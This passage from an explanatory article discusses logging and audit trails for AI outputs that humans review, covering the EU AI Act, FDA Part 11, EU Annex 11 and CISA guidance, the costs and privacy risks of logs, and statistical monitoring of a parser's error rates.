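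The system should still store any explanation the dispatcher saw, because it may have influenced the approval. CISA and its co-authors consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial plants.

### What the rules require

Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover logs. They apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems are not yet in force. Article 12 requires makers to design these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

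Article 12 lists specific minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, so a log could plausibly satisfy it without showing what was on a reviewer's screen. That would make it hard to establish whether the human oversight that Article 14 requires had any effect. A six-month retention period is also short for medicine, where a patient may discover the harm from a wrong summary years later.

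In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records that other FDA rules require, including those of drug makers. Systems must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of when people create, change or delete a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. FDA has used enforcement discretion for parts of the rule since 2003.

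These rules predate language models and apply most clearly to the final record. If an expert approves a model's draft, Part 11 covers the expert's recorded judgement, and Suzuki has to assume that the company keeps the draft with it. A company that discards the prompt and the raw output could have a complete audit trail of signatures and still be unable to explain an error.

Annex 11 is the EU's counterpart for computer systems in drug manufacturing. Under the current version, from 2011, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions. They should also document the reasons for those changes and deletions and review the trail regularly. GMP Compliance's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that the planned revision strengthens controls on data integrity, audit trails and electronic signatures. When GMP Publishing's *European GMP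 regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* appeared, the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments but not yet reviewed them in detail. GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that most deadlines in the inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028 fall in the last quarter of 2028.

The OT guidance from CISA and its partners advises owners to log an AI system's inputs, outputs and times, and to give the AI an identity in the log separate from any user's or machine's. Otherwise, if a parser wrote to the database under a dispatcher's login, its entries would look as if the dispatcher had typed them. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one.

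### What logging costs

Text records take little storage. If the record for one notice takes 20 kilobytes, 2,000 notices a day add up to about 15 gigabytes a year. Long documents take more, but a system can store each version once and refer to it by its hash.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the log of a hospital's summary tool contains a second copy of much of the patient's record, which must also be secured. A plant's log likewise copies operational data, and the agencies warn that attackers could use centralised operational data to plan more targeted attacks. A hospital can limit who may read the log and delete the text after a set period. If it keeps the hashes, it can still confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can no longer reconstruct the decision from its own files.

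A manager could also use logs of review times to monitor staff, for example by disciplining the dispatcher who spent four seconds on the Brennan notice or ranking all dispatchers by speed. Dispatchers who expect this may leave each notice on the screen for ten seconds without reading it, which would make the times worthless as evidence. An airline could reduce the problem by reporting review times only for whole shifts and opening an individual's entries only after an incident, under rules agreed with staff beforehand.

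Some logs cost money but don't make anyone safer because no one reads them. Reading a day's 2,000 records at two minutes each would take almost 67 hours, so programs have to do most of the reading.

### From logs to error rates

The share of outputs that reviewers reject is the simplest figure to take from a log, but it is ambiguous. If a parser gets 2% of notices wrong and dispatchers catch 60% of those errors, they reject 1.2% of all notices, not counting any they reject by mistake. A fall to 0.6% could mean that the parser now makes half as many errors or that the dispatchers catch half as many. To tell which, someone has to recheck a random sample without seeing the first verdict.

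For monitoring, CISA and its co-authors suggest performance indicators and statistical process control, which flags values outside the range that chance would normally produce. The airline could apply statistical process control to the daily sample of 100 records that it already uses to decide whether to switch the parser off. At an error rate of 2%, it should find about 14 errors in a week's 700 records, with a standard deviation of 3.7. An upper limit set three standard deviations above that average is about 25 errors, and chance alone would exceed it roughly once in eight years. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the weekly count would have about a two-thirds chance of exceeding the limit.

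The airline can check a hosted model for changes more directly by sending it the same 200 old notices every morning and comparing the results with stored ones. A few differences are normal, so the airline first needs to know how many to expect. A change as large as the one that emptied 185 of 300 outputs would be obvious on the first day, and dispatchers could switch to manual entry before planning any flights with the new results.

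Logs also help find past errors. After the Brennan diversion, someone can search for every notice that contains U/S and has a record marked "closed". If the log also lists the flight plans that used each record, dispatchers can find those plans too.
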